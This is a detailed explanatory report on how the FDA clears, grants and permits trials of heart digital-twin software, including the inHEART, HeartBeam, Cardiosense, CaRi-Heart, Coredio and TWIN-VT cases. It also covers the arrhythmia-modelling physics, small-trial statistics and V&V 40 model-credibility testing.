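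The evidence varies with how much a device differs from the one it is compared with. For its 2024 clearance, inHEART compared its heart-modeling software with the previous version, which the FDA had cleared in 2022. The main difference was a machine-learning module that made the first tracing of the heart on a CT scan, a job experts had previously done by hand or with semi-automated tools. The company trained the module on 796 scans before the 100-scan test described earlier, in which experts corrected its tracings.

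The company also set the acceptance criteria, reasoning that the module was meant to speed up the experts' work, not to replace it. After correction, the volume of each main chamber had to be within 15 mL and 10% of the reference. For the inside of the right ventricle, the average difference was 14.99 mL, or 11%, and the median was 7%. In its summary, the company reports that the software met every criterion but doesn't specify whether the average or the median counted.

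Clearance letters contain little about how well a product works. In its letter to inHEART, the FDA allowed the company to market the software for the stated uses but said that a finding of equivalence did not mean the software complied with the other requirements of federal law. The stated uses are broad and modest. The software gives qualified professionals tools for reading and interpreting images, reporting on them and planning treatment, and the users are "solely responsible for making all final patient management decisions".

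The trade press described a more ambitious product. Brusco (2024) reported the clearance of an "AI-driven digital twin of the heart" and repeated two of inHEART's claims about ablation, in which doctors destroy the tissue that causes a dangerous heart rhythm. The company said that using its models cut procedure times by 60% and recurrences by 38% in early evaluations. Neither figure appears in the company's summary for the FDA, and the 510(k) did not depend on either. AuntMinnie also reported that the AI module analyzes CT or magnetic resonance images, but the FDA's record limits the module to CT scans of adults. The FDA's database lists the product under "Automated Radiological Image Processing Software", which fairly describes what the FDA reviewed.

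### When the FDA and a company disagree about equivalence

Companies sometimes contest judgments about equivalence. HeartBeam makes a credit-card-sized recorder that captures the heart's electrical signals in three directions. Its newer software converts these signals into an approximation of a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), which shows the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles. The software uses a standard ECG from each patient to personalize the conversion, but it does not simulate the heart, and HeartBeam does not market it as a digital twin.

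In November 2025, the FDA found HeartBeam's software not substantially equivalent. The company responded that its clinical study had met its goals and that changing the proposed labeling could resolve the agency's concerns. It appealed, and the FDA cleared the software on December 8. An appeal officially takes about 60 days, but this one took just over two weeks, according to Fierce Biotech's *HeartBeam swells on turning FDA rejection into ECG clearance*.

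The predicate was the HomeTrak Plus, an older recorder that also derived 12 leads from three. HeartBeam argued that the two devices had the same intended use and used similar mathematics. But HomeTrak used wet electrodes in different positions on the body, and HeartBeam's table lists the older device's frequency response and recording duration as "not specified". HeartBeam relied on its own tests to address the differences, including a main study of 127 patients and a 45-patient study of whether the device's position affected the signal.

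Doctors may use the reconstructed ECG only to assess normal rhythm and six rhythm disturbances that are not life-threatening. They may not use it to look for a heart attack, and it does not replace a standard 12-lead ECG. These limits are consistent with HeartBeam's account that the dispute was largely about labeling, but the FDA does not normally publish its refusal letters, so this account comes from only one side. DAIC's *HeartBeam Earns FDA Clearance for 12-Lead Synthesis Software* (2025) reports that the company plans to seek permission to detect heart attacks. That would require a new submission and probably much more evidence, because missing a heart attack is more dangerous than missing an extra beat.

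### Why a cleared device is not an "approved" one

The rule that inHEART's letter cites, 21 CFR 807.97, applies to every device that reaches the market through a 510(k). Under the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval". A company that uses its 510(k) to suggest that the FDA has officially approved its device is misbranding it, which is illegal. An advertisement could break the rule without using the word "approved" if it gave the same impression.

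The rule regulates how companies present their products, so a journalist who writes "FDA approved" by mistake does not normally misbrand anything. A company can still accurately state that the FDA cleared its software for a particular use.

Makers of devices with premarket approval have more freedom to refer to FDA approval in labeling and advertising. The law once barred them from doing so, but Congress repealed that restriction in 1997, according to the FDA's *Labeling Requirements Misbranding*. The wording of 807.97 covers only premarket notification (the formal name for a 510(k)), not De Novo grants, and the FDA did not cite the rule in a De Novo letter it sent in May 2026. The general ban on misleading labeling still applies to devices with De Novo grants.

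### De Novo: can rules for a new type of device control its risks?

The De Novo route lets a company with a low-risk invention and no predicate avoid premarket approval. Congress created the route in 1997. At first, a company could use it only after the FDA had refused its 510(k), but since 2012, companies that find no suitable predicate have been able to apply directly. The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) states that one aim of its rules is to spare the agency and industry unnecessary premarket approval reviews. HeartFlow used this route for its original FFR-CT software.

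The FDA must decide whether general controls, alone or with special controls, can provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. If so, it puts the device in class I or II and defines the new device type. Companies can then use the device as a predicate in later 510(k) submissions.

For example, the May 2026 letter concerned software Cardiosense had submitted that estimates pulmonary capillary wedge pressure in some patients with heart failure. Doctors use this measurement to judge the pressure on the left side of the heart, and usually take it by passing a catheter through the heart into an artery of the lung. The software estimates it from outside the body and indicates whether it is above or below 18 mmHg. The FDA identified three risks: a doctor might misread the result or rely too much on it, the estimate might be wrong, or the software might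 fail to give a usable one.

The FDA then wrote special controls to address these risks. The maker of any device of this type must compare the device's estimates with a reference measurement across the full range of pressures and report 95% confidence intervals. The patients in the study must represent those who will use the device, including by race, sex and age. The maker must also test whether users misinterpret the output, summarize the clinical results in the labeling and monitor the software's performance after it goes on sale.

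By law, the FDA has 120 days to decide. It received this request on November 17, 2025 and granted it 186 days later, though the total may include time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

CaRi-Heart, which received its De Novo grant in July 2026, measures changes that inflammation causes in the fat around the coronary arteries, according to AuntMinnie's *Caristo Diagnostics secures FDA authorization for coronary inflammation software*. It does not simulate blood flow or build a working model of the heart, so it is a digital twin only in a very loose sense.

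In its *Total Product Life Cycle* database, the FDA defines the new device type as software that uses inputs such as images and risk factors to predict long-term cardiovascular outcomes. The definition does not mention inflammation, which news reports emphasized. The software is intended for preventive care, not for emergencies or for directing treatment of current disease. The entry lists one grant, to Caristo, and does not name the product, but the description matches CaRi-Heart.

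CaRi-Heart had much more evidence behind it than inHEART's 100 scans. HCPLive (2026) reports that Caristo's submission drew on studies in large independent populations and outcomes from the ORFAN registry. MedTech Dive describes a UK study of the company's technology that followed more than 40,000 people for a median of 2.7 years. Patients without an obstructed artery accounted for about two-thirds of the major cardiac events and cardiac deaths, and the technology separated those at very high risk from those at low or medium risk.

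Predicting risk does not necessarily help the patient. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments and tests to use, was more cautious than the FDA. NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* recommends using the software only in research while scientists gather more evidence and identify treatments that reduce coronary inflammation and cardiac death. The two decisions are compatible because the FDA decided whether Caristo could sell the software for a stated purpose, while NICE decided whether a health service should use it.

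### Premarket approval and the legal meaning of "effective"

In premarket approval, the company has to provide reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective, without relying on a predicate. The FDA's approval covers that device for its stated uses, and a competitor cannot cite it to get 510(k) clearance for a similar product.

21 CFR 860.7, the regulation that defines effectiveness, also matters for De Novo requests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is effective when valid scientific evidence shows that its use "will provide clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population. The definition assumes that people use the device as intended, with adequate directions and warnings.

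FDA guidance on uncertainty in premarket approval and De Novo decisions describes the standard for safety as probable benefits that outweigh the probable risks. For diagnostic software, much of the risk comes from what a doctor does after a wrong result.

Evidence of effectiveness is supposed to come mainly from well-controlled investigations. The FDA can also accept other valid evidence, such as partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories from qualified experts, but not isolated case reports or unsupported opinions.

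A diagnostic device can provide "clinically significant results" without being shown to improve patients' outcomes. The special controls for pressure-estimating software require agreement with a reference measurement, but not a trial showing that patients live longer or spend less time in the hospital when their doctors use the software. The FDA nonetheless concluded that the controls provide reasonable assurance of effectiveness. In this case at least, it counted a sufficiently accurate measurement that doctors can use as a clinically significant result.

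That standard is defensible for a test. A thermometer is useful even if no trial has shown that thermometers save lives, and running a trial of every new diagnostic tool would be slow and expensive. But "effective" in the legal sense means less than many patients would assume. Even premarket approval would not prove that a diagnostic heart model improves health, unless the company had claimed that benefit and the FDA had reviewed evidence for it.

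### Breakthrough designation

A company can announce an FDA breakthrough designation before it has permission to sell the device. The designation is for devices that could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and that meet another criterion, such as offering significant advantages over existing options. The company gets priority review and more frequent contact with FDA staff, but it still has to obtain clearance, a De Novo grant or approval under the same legal tests. The FDA awards the designation based on the device's promise, often before the main studies are complete.

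Coredio, a California startup, received the designation for software that comes much closer to most definitions of a digital twin than CaRi-Heart does. The software fits a physics-based model of the heart and circulation to each patient, then combines the model with machine learning and readings from a smartwatch and a blood pressure cuff. It estimates four quantities that doctors use to manage heart failure: the filling pressure of the left ventricle, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, the resistance of the blood vessels, and the heart's output relative to body size.

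BriefGlance's *Coredio's AI Gets FDA Nod to Fight Heart Failure at Home* (2026) reports only the designation and a place in an FDA advisory program, though its headline could easily suggest that the FDA had authorized the software. Coredio was still comparing its estimates with catheter measurements and had not yet submitted its 510(k). The FDA does not normally name designated devices until it has authorized them, so the public evidence for the designation comes from the company.

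Coredio will need a predicate for a 510(k). The Cardiosense software, which the FDA authorized six days before the article appeared, could be one. The definition of its device type includes estimates of the left ventricle's filling pressure, one of Coredio's four outputs. But vessel resistance and heart output are not pressures, so the definition doesn't obviously cover them. Coredio might have to seek clearance for fewer measurements, find another predicate or file a De Novo request of its own. Whichever it chooses, the comparison with catheter measurements will probably be central to its case.

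## Heart twins used in FDA-permitted trials

Coredio can compare its estimates with catheter measurements without letting the estimates affect anyone's treatment. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, however, used digital twins to choose where doctors should burn heart tissue in ten patients with ventricular tachycardia (VT). The FDA had not authorized their software for sale, so the researchers needed an investigational device exemption (IDE).

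### What an exemption permits

The rules for IDEs are in 21 CFR part 812. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve the study. The application describes the study plan, the risks, the results of earlier tests and what patients will be told before they consent. The study can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.

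The FDA considers whether the likely benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge outweigh the risks, and whether the plan is scientifically sound. The researchers do not have to show that the device works, since that is usually what they want to find out. Since 2012, the law has also barred the FDA from refusing an investigational device exemption (IDE) merely because the study might not support a later application to sell the device. The agency can therefore permit a very small trial without implying that the results would be enough for authorization. Meanwhile, the sponsor may not promote the device or represent it as safe or effective for the use under study.

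A study may not need an investigational device exemption (IDE) if nobody acts on the software's predictions. The IDE regulation also exempts some noninvasive diagnostic tests if doctors confirm the results with an established method. The Johns Hopkins software needed an IDE because a wrong prediction could lead a doctor to destroy healthy muscle or miss the source of the arrhythmia.

The phrase "FDA-approved trial" is accurate, because the FDA approves IDE applications, but readers can easily take it to mean that the FDA approved the product. The Johns Hopkins University press release *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* uses the phrase for the ventricular tachycardia trial, and Physics World used it for an earlier trial that the group was planning.

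Companies often run an IDE study to collect evidence for a later application. Abbott designed one to win approval for a catheter that was still investigational when the company announced 12-month results (Hodson, 2026, *Duo Ablation Catheter Shows Positive Outcomes for Treating Complex AFib*). Atman Health, which is developing AI to manage heart failure drugs, plans to apply for an IDE after a year and file a De Novo request within two years (Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*).

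### How an electrical twin locates an arrhythmia

In a healthy heart, an electrical wave crosses the ventricles once per beat and dies out, because the cells behind it need time to recover before they can fire again. A heart attack leaves scar, which does not conduct, but narrow channels of living muscle often survive within it and conduct slowly. A wave that creeps through such a channel may come out after the muscle beyond has recovered. It can then excite that muscle again and keep circling. For the loop to last, each trip around it must take longer than the cells' recovery:

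L > v × T

Here L is the length of the loop, v the speed of the wave and T the recovery time. With illustrative values of 0.6 meters per second and 0.3 seconds, the loop must be longer than 18 cm. If the wave slows to 0.2 meters per second, 6 cm is enough, and a loop that short can fit around a scar. In ablation, doctors burn the narrow channel so that the wave cannot complete the circuit.

*Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025), a study with doctors in London, gives the fullest description of the group's method. Each patient had a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan with a contrast agent that makes scar look bright. The researchers used the brightness to sort the muscle into healthy tissue, dense scar and a border zone between them. They built a mesh of about four million points, roughly 0.4 mm apart,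 and added the direction of the muscle fibers, which affects how fast the electrical wave travels.

A computer solved an equation for the spread of the wave across the mesh. In its usual form, this is

∂V/∂t = ∇ · (D∇V) − I_ion / C_m

where V is the voltage across the cell membrane, D describes how easily current spreads in each direction, I_ion is the current that ions carry through the membrane, and C_m is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first term on the right lets each patch of muscle excite its neighbors, and the second describes how the cells in the patch respond.

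The researchers tried to start an arrhythmia in the model from seven places in the left ventricle. At each one, they simulated six regular beats followed by up to three early ones. An early beat may arrive when one path is still recovering and another is ready to conduct, which can start a loop. If the wave circled at least twice, the researchers made a small piece of the channel electrically dead, as a burn would, and ran the test again. Burns can create new circuits, so they repeated the process until they could no longer start any arrhythmia in the model.

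The model takes the shape of the heart and its scar from the patient's scan, but most of its electrical behavior is generic. The cell currents come from a published model of human heart cells, the changes in the border zone come from earlier experiments, and a standard rule sets the fiber directions. The model also ignores the drugs a patient takes, so two patients with identical scars would get identical predictions even if one took a drug that changed how the heart conducts electricity.

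The boundary of the scar is uncertain too. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* proposes simulating several plausible versions of each patient's scar and combining the results into a heat map of targets. The method also compares the ECG each simulated circuit would produce with the patient's own recording, a check that the MRI scan alone cannot provide.

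Solving the equation takes hours. The Johns Hopkins group has developed an AI model, DIMON, that takes seconds on a personal computer to predict how the wave spreads. The group tested it on 1,000 digital twins, according to Hopkins Medicine's *A Digital 'Twin' for Individualized Cardiology* (2025). The test shows how well DIMON reproduces the simulation, but not how well it predicts the behavior of a real heart.

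### Predicted circuits and measured ones

The London study did compare the twins' predictions with catheter results from real hearts. All 18 patients had conventional ablation, in which doctors trigger the arrhythmia and trace its circuit with a catheter. The doctors and the modelers did not see each other's results.

*Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same patients, reported that the predicted sites included 21 of the 26 zones where the catheter found slow conduction. Williamson reports in *Digital heart twin offers potential new tool for treating dangerous heart rhythms* that abnormal electrical signals were also 41% more frequent at predicted sites than elsewhere. Slow conduction only suggests where a circuit might form, so the second paper examined the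 circuits themselves.

The doctors triggered 43 arrhythmias but found the critical part of the circuit in only 16, partly because many patients could not tolerate the fast rhythm long enough for mapping. In 13 of those 16, the critical site was within 5 mm of a predicted target. Waight and colleagues also divided each heart into 17 standard segments. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

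| | Catheter found a critical site | Catheter found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin predicted a site | 13 | 47 | 60 |
| Twin predicted none | 3 | 243 | 246 |
| Total | 16 | 290 | 306 |

Sensitivity was 81.3% and specificity 83.8%, but positive predictive value was only 21.7%. The negative predictive value was high (98.8%) partly because only about 5% of segments contained a critical site. Guessing "none" for every segment would have been right about 95% of the time.

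The 47 extra predictions could be false alarms or real circuits that the doctors missed. Waight and colleagues favor the second explanation. They point out that the twins were tested from more places than the patients' hearts were. They also note that doctors mapped the outer surface of the heart in only five patients, although over 40% of the predicted circuits ran through it. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that the extra circuits exist. The researchers accept that nobody can know from this study whether burning the extra sites would prevent recurrences.

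The twins did poorly at a simpler task, identifying patients with an arrhythmia that doctors could trigger. The researchers could start VT in all 18 models, but doctors could start a regular VT in only 15 of the patients. Sensitivity was therefore 100%, but the other three patients were all false positives.

### The TWIN-VT trial

The Johns Hopkins trial, TWIN-VT, was the first to use the predictions to guide treatment. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in April 2026 in a letter by the cardiologist Jonathan Chrispin and colleagues, *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia*. According to the letter, the FDA limited the study to one institution and 10 participants.

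Johns Hopkins University's registry entry, *Ablation at Virtual-hEart pRedicted Targets for VT (AVERT-VT)*, almost certainly describes the same trial under an earlier name, since it has the same lead investigator, hospital, method and number of patients. The trial had no control group, and everyone knew which treatment the patients were getting. An older version of the entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Ablation at Virtual-hEart pRedicted Targets for VT*, lists 30 participants, three times as many as took part.

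All ten patients had survived heart attacks. The team built each twin from a contrast MRI scan and loaded its targets into the navigation system that shows doctors where the catheter is. Under the protocol, which the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2018) reproduces, doctors first tried to trigger VT. They then steered the catheter to each target, burned it, and confirmed that the mark left on the map lined up with the planned one. Afterward, they tried to trigger VT again.

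They could not do so in any of the ten patients, and there were no complications around the time of the procedure. The Johns Hopkins press release claims a 100% long-term success rate, but a summary of the letter, epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026), reports that 8 of 10 patients had no recurrence over an average of about 13 months.

Two of the ten patients had an episode of VT within a month of the procedure, and their implanted defibrillators stopped it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Doctors Used 'Digital Twins' of Patients' Hearts to Fix Their Irregular Heartbeats*. Neither had another during the follow-up, so all ten were free of the arrhythmia after the first month. The other eight had no recurrence at all. They had also stopped taking drugs for their arrhythmia, which makes their result more impressive, while the two who had a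 recurrence had reduced their doses.

The claim about speed is harder to assess. Smithsonian magazine, citing *Science News*, reports that the twins cut a procedure from about three hours to about 30 minutes. In the London study, conventional procedures took an average of 227 minutes, including about 37 minutes of burning. So the 30 minutes probably cover only part of the procedure, unless the Johns Hopkins doctors made far fewer burns. Chrispin told AP that doctors may be able to burn less tissue with a twin's help. The London study gives little support for that, because the predicted targets covered an average of 10.9 square centimeters per patient, almost as much as the 11.5 that doctors burned without seeing the predictions.

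### How much ten patients can show

The press release compares the 100% success rate it reports with 60% for conventional ablation. If 8 of 10 patients had no recurrence, the observed rate is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the data are compatible with a true success rate well below 60% or close to 100%.

Another way to judge the result is to suppose that the twins added nothing and the true rate was 60%. The chance that at least eight of ten patients would still do well is

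P = 45(0.6)⁸(0.4)² + 10(0.6)⁹(0.4) + (0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 ≈ 0.17

The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten successes. About one trial in six would therefore look at least this good by luck.

If all ten patients are counted as successes, the interval becomes 69% to 100%, and the chance of such a result at a true rate of 60% falls to 0.6%. The case for a benefit over conventional ablation therefore depends largely on whether the two early episodes count as recurrences. The registered outcome, freedom from VT at one year, could be interpreted to include or exclude them. Researchers sometimes have good reason to disregard episodes that occur while the heart is healing, but the comparison is fair only if the 60% figure disregards them too. Epocrates describes that benchmark as a recurrence rate of about 40%, which suggests that eight of ten is the better match.

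The benchmark is uncertain. Waight and colleagues cite recurrence rates of 16% to 66% after conventional ablation in patients whose scars come from blocked arteries, so the procedure succeeds in 34% to 84% of them. An 80% success rate falls within that range, and a hospital with carefully selected patients and very experienced doctors might reach it without a twin.

The immediate results are not decisive either. After conventional ablation, doctors could not trigger an arrhythmia in 16 of the 18 London patients. At that success rate, ten successes in ten patients would occur about 31% of the time. No complications in ten patients is also compatible with a true complication rate as high as 31%.

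TWIN-VT provides even less evidence about diagnostic accuracy. Every participant already had a diagnosis, and the trial tested a treatment that combined the model's predictions with the doctor's skill and the burns themselves. If a twin gave five targets and only one lay on a real circuit, burning all five could cure the patient without revealing that the other four were wrong. The London study is more informative on this point because its doctors mapped the hearts without knowing the predictions.

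### Larger trials

The Johns Hopkins team hopes to run a larger study with other hospitals. Babak Nazer, a heart rhythm specialist at the University of Washington who was not involved in TWIN-VT, said larger studies would show whether the method is "a game-changer or a physiologically elegant widget". A trial that randomly assigned patients to twin-guided or conventional ablation would need roughly 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 80%.

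Other groups are testing related tools. The University of California, San Diego is enrolling patients by invitation in a study of computer analysis of ECGs and heart scans to guide VT ablation, according to its *Computational Cardiac Imaging Analysis to Guide Ventricular Tachycardia Ablation Procedures (AI-VT)*. BiotechHunter's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* describes a completed trial with 119 participants that compared conventional ablation with ablation guided by a three-dimensional model made from a CT scan. The model showed detailed anatomy and suggested targets, so the trial may show how much a detailed map of the heart alone helps doctors.

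Trials are further along in atrial fibrillation, a more common and usually less dangerous arrhythmia of the heart's upper chambers. In an early Johns Hopkins study of ten patients, only one returned for another ablation, according to Physics World. The group then compared the standard procedure, which isolates the veins that enter the heart from the lungs, with the same procedure plus ablation of targets identified by a twin. Johns Hopkins University's *Comparing Pulmonary Vein Isolation to Pulmonary Vein Isolation + OPTIMA Ablation* lists that trial as completed, and DecenTrialz's listing of the same name gives its enrollment as 67 patients. In a randomized trial of another system, CUVIA, presented in August 2025, twin guidance reduced recurrences after ablation for persistent atrial fibrillation, according to ESC's *Digital twin technology helps reduce the recurrence of atrial arrhythmias*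 (2025). One of the trial's researchers, Hui-Nam Pak, is named as the inventor on a patent application for the system.

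## How the computer model itself is tested

A trial such as TWIN-VT tests a whole treatment, so engineers also test the computer model separately. The FDA has a framework for judging the results. The aim is to establish the model's credibility, which the FDA defines as trust in a model's predictions based on all the available evidence.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks, without involving patients, that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. Code verification checks for bugs, for example by running the program on a problem with a known exact answer, such as steady flow through a straight tube. Calculation verification estimates the numerical error that comes from dividing space and time into small steps. Suppose software calculates an FFR-CT of 0.840 on a coarse mesh, 0.820 after engineers halve the size of the mesh elements, and 0.815 after they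 halve it again. The second change is a quarter of the first. If that pattern continues, an infinitely fine mesh would lower the result by only about another 0.002.

A program can solve its equations correctly even if they don't describe the heart accurately, so the model also needs validation, which compares its predictions with real measurements. These measurements should be independent of the data used to build the model. Calibration, in which developers adjust a model until it fits some data, is usually weaker evidence.

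Uncertainty quantification estimates how far errors in the inputs could shift the output. In the earlier invented example, a narrowing had an FFR-CT of 0.84. That value falls to 0.81 if the channel is 5% narrower than the software's tracing, or if the resistance of the small vessels is 20% lower than the value used in the software. With both errors, it falls to 0.77, below the 0.80 cut-off. If the errors are independent and have standard deviations of 5% and 20%, the chance that the true value is 0.80 or lower is a little under one in five.

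*Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling using patient-specific cardiac modeling* (Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues, 2022), a study by scientists at the FDA and King's College London, proposes a strict rule for such cases. If the uncertainty in a patient's measured input is large enough to change the tool's recommendation, the tool is not reliable for that patient. The tool would probably fail this test for many patients with values near 0.80. Developers rarely run the analysis for each new patient because it takes too much computing. The error figures in HeartFlow's report to doctors come from the patients in the NXT trial, so they don't show how uncertain an individual patient's value is.

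Researchers seldom report all three activities. Tudor and colleagues reviewed 149 studies, and only two used the standard abbreviation for these activities, VVUQ. This count misses researchers who did the work under another name, but the 2026 review *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* found the same general pattern in its own set of studies. The FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* page states that many models have never been rigorously evaluated and that good measurements from living people are scarce.

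### From a question to a level of risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much testing a medical device's model needs. FDA scientists helped develop it, and the agency built on it in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. According to the FDA's abstract of the guidance, companies often failed to explain clearly why anyone should trust their models. The guidance applies to 510(k), De Novo, PMA and IDE applications, but its recommendations are not binding.

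An imaginary FFR-CT tool illustrates the process. Doctors use it for patients with stable chest pain and a narrowing on a CT scan. In one version, they decide whether to send a patient for catheterization based on the tool's result alone. In the other, they also consider the patient's symptoms, the scan itself and an exercise test.

The company starts by stating the *question of interest*, which has to be about the real world, not the model. In a 2024 FDA webinar, the agency's Pras Pathmanathan gave "is the device safe" as an example of a question that is too broad. A suitable question for a heart digital twin would be "Does this patient have a narrowing that limits flow enough to justify catheterization?"

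The next step is to state the *context of use*, which covers what the model simulates, its inputs and outputs, and what other information helps to answer the question. The two versions of the tool could run identical code on identical scans and still have different contexts of use. With one version, a patient whose value is 0.80 or lower goes to the catheterization laboratory, while with the other, that value is one of several findings to consider.

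*Model influence* is the weight the model's output carries compared with the other information. Pathmanathan rated it toward the low end for software whose output doctors are supposed to combine with other sources, and at the high end for software that determines a patient's treatment by itself. Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, added that influence is generally much higher when the model is the device than when a company simulates a device such as a metal implant to support an application.

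Those comments leave some room for argument about real FFR-CT products. The FDA authorized HeartFlow's software for use "in conjunction with" the patient's history, symptoms and other tests. But a doctor may order FFR-CT because the other tests were inconclusive, and its result may then be decisive. A company that claims low influence should therefore have some evidence, beyond the label's wording, of how doctors use the output.

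*Decision consequence* is the harm that would follow from a wrong answer to the question, regardless of the model's role in reaching it. The FDA's HeartFlow summary, which Innolitics reproduces, lists the main possible harms. A false positive can lead to an unnecessary angiogram or stent, with a risk of heart attack, stroke or death. A false negative can leave a serious narrowing untreated, which may also lead to a heart attack or death. The FDA wants companies to consider both the severity and likelihood of harm. In patients with stable symptoms, the worst outcomes are possible but uncommon, so "medium-high" seems a fair rating. The rating is the same for both versions of the tool because they address the same question.

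Influence and consequence together determine the *model risk*, which is the possibility that the model will contribute to a wrong decision that harms someone. Pathmanathan explained at the webinar that this step does not assess how robust the model is. The company rates the risk as if the decision could be wrong, then uses the rating to decide how rigorously to test the model. The tool that decides alone has a high or medium-high model risk, while the supplementary tool's risk is perhaps medium.

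### How the risk sets the evidence

The company then divides the testing into *credibility factors*, such as the quality of the software or the number of samples in an experiment. For each factor, it lists levels of rigor and chooses one as its goal. Pathmanathan's slides (2024) give three levels for the number of samples in a bench test: one, several, or enough for statistical analysis. A medium risk would justify the middle level. If the risk falls between two levels, the company should normally choose the more rigorous one, though it can argue for the other.

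The table shows how the goals for the imaginary tool might differ. They are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

| What the company tests | Tool supplements other tests | Tool decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Tests of individual components | Full quality assurance under a recognized standard |
| Mesh | Refinement study in one patient's arteries | Refinement study in many patients, including some with unusual anatomy |
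| Uncertain inputs | Vary the most influential inputs one at a time | Vary the inputs together and count how often the result crosses 0.80 |
| Agreement with the pressure wire | Accuracy in the intended patients | Accuracy in enough of those patients to rule out a high rate of missed disease |

An FFR-CT company must test its software against patient data even if the software plays only a supplementary role in diagnosis. The special controls for this type of device, which are part of a binding regulation, require every maker to compare the output with a clinically acceptable method. The guidance helps a company decide how much more testing to do.

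V&V 40 is written as if companies will validate models with controlled bench experiments. Such experiments suit a model of how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, because that heating is hard to measure inside a patient. They suit patient simulations less well, and the FDA accepts a wider range of evidence, which its guidance divides into eight categories. These include comparisons with animals or patients, comparisons of a virtual population with a real one, and evidence that a model reproduces known behavior it wasn't programmed to show. The FDA recommends that every application cover code verification, calculation verification, and either validation or some other evidence that the model reproduces real-world behavior.

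Before doing the tests, a company can send the FDA its plan and ask whether the evidence would be enough. Afterward, it has to argue that the results support the intended use, and it may succeed even if it missed some of its goals. No formula converts the results into a credibility score. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist on the webinar panel, called the justification "somewhat subjective sometimes". This flexibility lets one framework cover both spinal implants and blood flow, but two companies with similar products could set quite different goals, and FDA reviewers would have to notice the difference.

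### HeartFlow's bench and animal evidence

The FDA granted HeartFlow's De Novo request in 2014, four years before V&V 40 existed, but the company had submitted several of the kinds of evidence that V&V 40 describes.

The bench evidence came from earlier studies of the flow solver, which its developers later licensed to HeartFlow. Researchers compared the solver's calculated velocities with measurements in a laboratory flow model, under both steady and pulsing flow. They measured the flow with laser Doppler anemometry, which determines a fluid's speed from the change in frequency of laser light scattered by particles moving in it. They also used phase-contrast MRI, which determines velocity from the effect of motion on the magnetic resonance signal. The FDA concluded that the tests provided quantitative evidence that the computing method was valid, but its public summary gives no figures for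 how closely the calculations and measurements agreed.

Tests like these isolate the solver well because researchers can control the shape of the laboratory model and measure the flow through it. For the same reason, they provide no evidence that the software can trace a heavily calcified artery or that its assumptions about a patient's small vessels are right. They mainly support the step in the FFR-CT calculation that computes pressure and velocity from shape and boundary conditions, which is also the least controversial step because the physics is well established.

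HeartFlow also cited published animal studies. The FDA accepted them as support for the technical methods but judged them insufficient to support the product's clinical usefulness, because animal models do not reproduce the anatomy and physiology of diseased human coronary arteries. The FDA therefore had to base its decision mainly on studies in patients.

HeartFlow's analysts can also introduce errors, because they correct tracings by hand. V&V 40 includes such "use error" in calculation verification. The company had different analysts process the same scans, and had individual analysts process a scan more than once. Some tests deliberately used the worst acceptable images, heavily diseased arteries and analysts with minimal training. The FDA found the variation acceptable but again published no figures. A report prepared for NICE describes a continuing check in which, each week, HeartFlow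 processed 5% of its commercial cases twice, about 60 patients at that time. Such checks can reveal inconsistent analysts but not a mistake that they all make.

The special controls require makers of later devices to do similar testing. They must do bench or other nonclinical testing of the flow calculation, and test whether results are consistent when multiple operators use scans that cover the range of quality likely in practice.

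### FDA scientists' test on 24 hearts

Galappaththige and colleagues studied what changes when a model represents an individual patient instead of a device or an average person, using electrical models of the left ventricle built from the scans of 24 patients. Developers of such models often check the mesh in one patient, if at all, and use the same resolution for everyone.

The researchers built four meshes for each patient, with average element edges from about 1 mm down to 0.275 mm. The finest averaged 69 million elements. They simulated one heartbeat on each mesh and treated the result from the finest as correct. On the second-finest mesh, with edges of about 0.43 mm, the error in the arrival time of the electrical wave was below 0.14 milliseconds per centimeter in 23 of the 24 patients and 0.46 in the other. Errors in the simulated ECG ranged from 1.7% to 10.9%.

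The researchers could not explain the outlier, and a developer who had checked only one of the other 23 patients would have had no warning of it. Checking every patient takes a lot of computation, and the study's simulations used about two years of processor time. The Johns Hopkins models described earlier have a similar mesh spacing, about 0.4 mm, although numerical error also depends on the solver and on what the model has to predict. Even the finest mesh in the study was coarser than the 0.1 mm that researchers in this field often consider high resolution, so the results treated as correct also contained some error.

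An error in one patient's model may not matter much when researchers use the 24 hearts together to test, say, a pacemaker setting, but in a clinical tool it can affect that patient's care. The study therefore suggests another option, which is for the software to hold back some of each new patient's data and check whether the model predicts it before anyone relies on the output. The researchers knew of no tool that does this automatically. This would be hard for FFR-CT because the most relevant data would come from the catheter procedure that the test is meant to avoid. Galappaththige and colleagues consider a prospective study of the final output in patients the best validation for most clinical tools.

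### Testing the learned parts

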